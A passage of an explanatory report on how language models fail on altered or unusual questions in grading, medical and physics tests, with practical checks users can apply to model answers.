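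The instructions partly explain this. They told the models to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly, and the models had to return a mark without writing any steps. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, so the results might differ for real students' work. Even so, the models marked much more accurately when they had no solution, so they could often tell a right answer from a wrong one but followed the false solution instead.

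A teacher who checked whether strong students scored higher than weak ones might not notice the problem, because the models still tended to give better answers higher marks. The correlation between their ranking and the human ranking fell only from 0.85 to 0.77.

Models can also make mistakes when they are given the correct answers. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) found errors in about 7% of 2,389 feedback messages that GPT-4 wrote for a statistics exam with the lecturers' answers supplied. The 7% includes errors of all kinds, and the model dates from 2023.

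### Why a high score can hide the problem

Most test questions are ones where the usual method works. If a share f of the questions have a detail that makes it fail, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − f) × (accuracy on standard questions) + f × (accuracy on altered questions)

Suppose 2% of the questions on an exam are altered, and a model gets 97% of the standard questions right but only 30% of the altered ones. Its overall score is 95.7%. If it improved to 90% on the altered questions, its overall score would rise to only 96.9%. Two models with nearly the same overall score can therefore differ greatly on the questions where mistakes are most likely.

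The answer options can raise scores too. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. A model that works out the right treatment should choose this option, because the treatment is no longer listed.

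All six models did worse. DeepSeek R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell furthest, from 80.9% to 42.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points.

Bedi and colleagues see this as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But medical questions often ask for the best of several options, and when the best one is removed, a test-taker may choose the next best. Models may also avoid "none of the other answers" because it is rarely correct. One could check this by replacing a wrong option with that phrase. The test has no such questions, so a program that always picks "none of the other answers" would get a perfect score.

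*From Small to Large* (2026) gave twelve current models four medical tests with the answer options removed. Two versions of MedGemma, a model specialised in medicine, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points. These losses show how much a multiple-choice score depends on seeing the choices, which a patient's description doesn't include. Open questions are harder for anyone because there are no options to eliminate, so the losses aren't evidence that a cue misled the models.

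Some models' training data may also have included the questions. Given only the four answer options, the strongest models reconstructed about a quarter of the missing questions. This may be only because easy questions are easier to guess, but a model that has memorized a question can answer it correctly without being able to handle an altered version.

An average can also hide a weakness in one type of question. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (2026), models came close to expert level overall on a prenatal diagnosis exam. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every matching question right, but on questions that described patients, even the best model was up to 25 points behind the chief physician. In MedEinst, models were especially likely to miss the change in cases involving pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, and early HIV infection. Both diseases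 can be dangerous to miss, and their symptoms overlap with those of common conditions such as anxiety and flu.

Test results also go out of date quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 questions about construction insurance rules in March 2026 but got all 58 right in April with the same prompt. The model's name stayed the same, so users would have had no warning of the change. An update could also make a model worse, so an organisation that relies on a model should keep a set of altered cases and rerun them.

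### Checks that users can make

One good check is to change the decisive condition and see whether the answer changes as it should. A user who asks about driving to the car wash to clean the car can also ask about going there to meet a friend, ideally in a new conversation so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the answer uses a formula, the user should check the method as well as the number. A model that switches from a linear formula to a logarithmic one when the rise in carbon dioxide becomes large has responded to the condition, but using the logarithmic formula both times is also right, because it works for small rises too.

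Good evidence supports using this check to test models, since paired questions such as those in CORE-100 revealed errors that single questions missed. But researchers haven't measured how many errors ordinary users would catch with it, and users have to know which condition matters.

Asking a model the same question again is a poor way to check its answer. Kim and colleagues asked the models each mARC-QA question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days. The models' answers were more consistent than their accuracy justified, so a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

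Users can also ask the model when the formula holds. This helps mainly if they then compare the conditions with the problem themselves, because the model may not act on its own list. Listing the necessary conditions didn't make GPT-5.4 more selective on CORE-100, and DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes called a formula invalid and then apparently used it anyway.

It may be better to ask about the doubtful condition separately from the rest of the task. When asked this way, models usually judged the impossible steps in Wu and colleagues' tasks correctly, but the researchers tried this only on problems that the models had already noticed.

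Checking units is quick and catches some invented formulas, such as W = k×V×C from the capacitor example, which has units of energy only if k is a voltage. But a unit check can't catch a missing factor of ½, and it can't distinguish the linear formula for carbon dioxide from the logarithmic one, because both give watts per square metre.

Limiting cases are often more revealing. If the cyclist rides half the distance at 30 km/h and the speed for the other half drops from 10 km/h towards zero, the trip takes longer and longer without limit. The average speed must therefore also approach zero, but averaging the two speeds gives a figure approaching 15 km/h. Similarly, if the well is only 3 metres deep, the frog gets out on the first day, but the rule of one metre a day predicts three days. This check works only at a limit where the two methods disagree. A very small rise in carbon dioxide would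 not expose the error in using a straight line, because the straight line is nearly correct there.

The support for these two checks is mostly this kind of reasoning, because the experiments on misused formulas didn't measure how many errors checking units or limiting cases would catch. Pang and colleagues' checklists of common mistakes provide some indirect evidence, since they improved physics scores whereas a general request to improve the answer did not.

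The best-supported check is to look up the right formula in a trusted source and give it to the model. DeepSeek V4 Flash did much better when given the formula than when it had to find the formula in a handbook. Someone still has to choose the right formula, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

Automatic search doesn't necessarily solve this. Adewuyi and colleagues note that their original and altered cases are so alike that an ordinary similarity search returns nearly the same documents for both. Their system adds a second search for important details that the first results don't cover, and gives the model extra instructions for the diagnosis. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both cases right in nine more of the 217 pairs. In a breakdown using GPT-4o, the instructions alone added seven pairs and the targeted search another six, so better documents were only part of the gain.

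The source also has to be correct and apply to the case. The physics markers did better with a true solution than with none, but far worse with a false one. A user who supplies the wrong formula may therefore cause an error that the model would otherwise have avoided.
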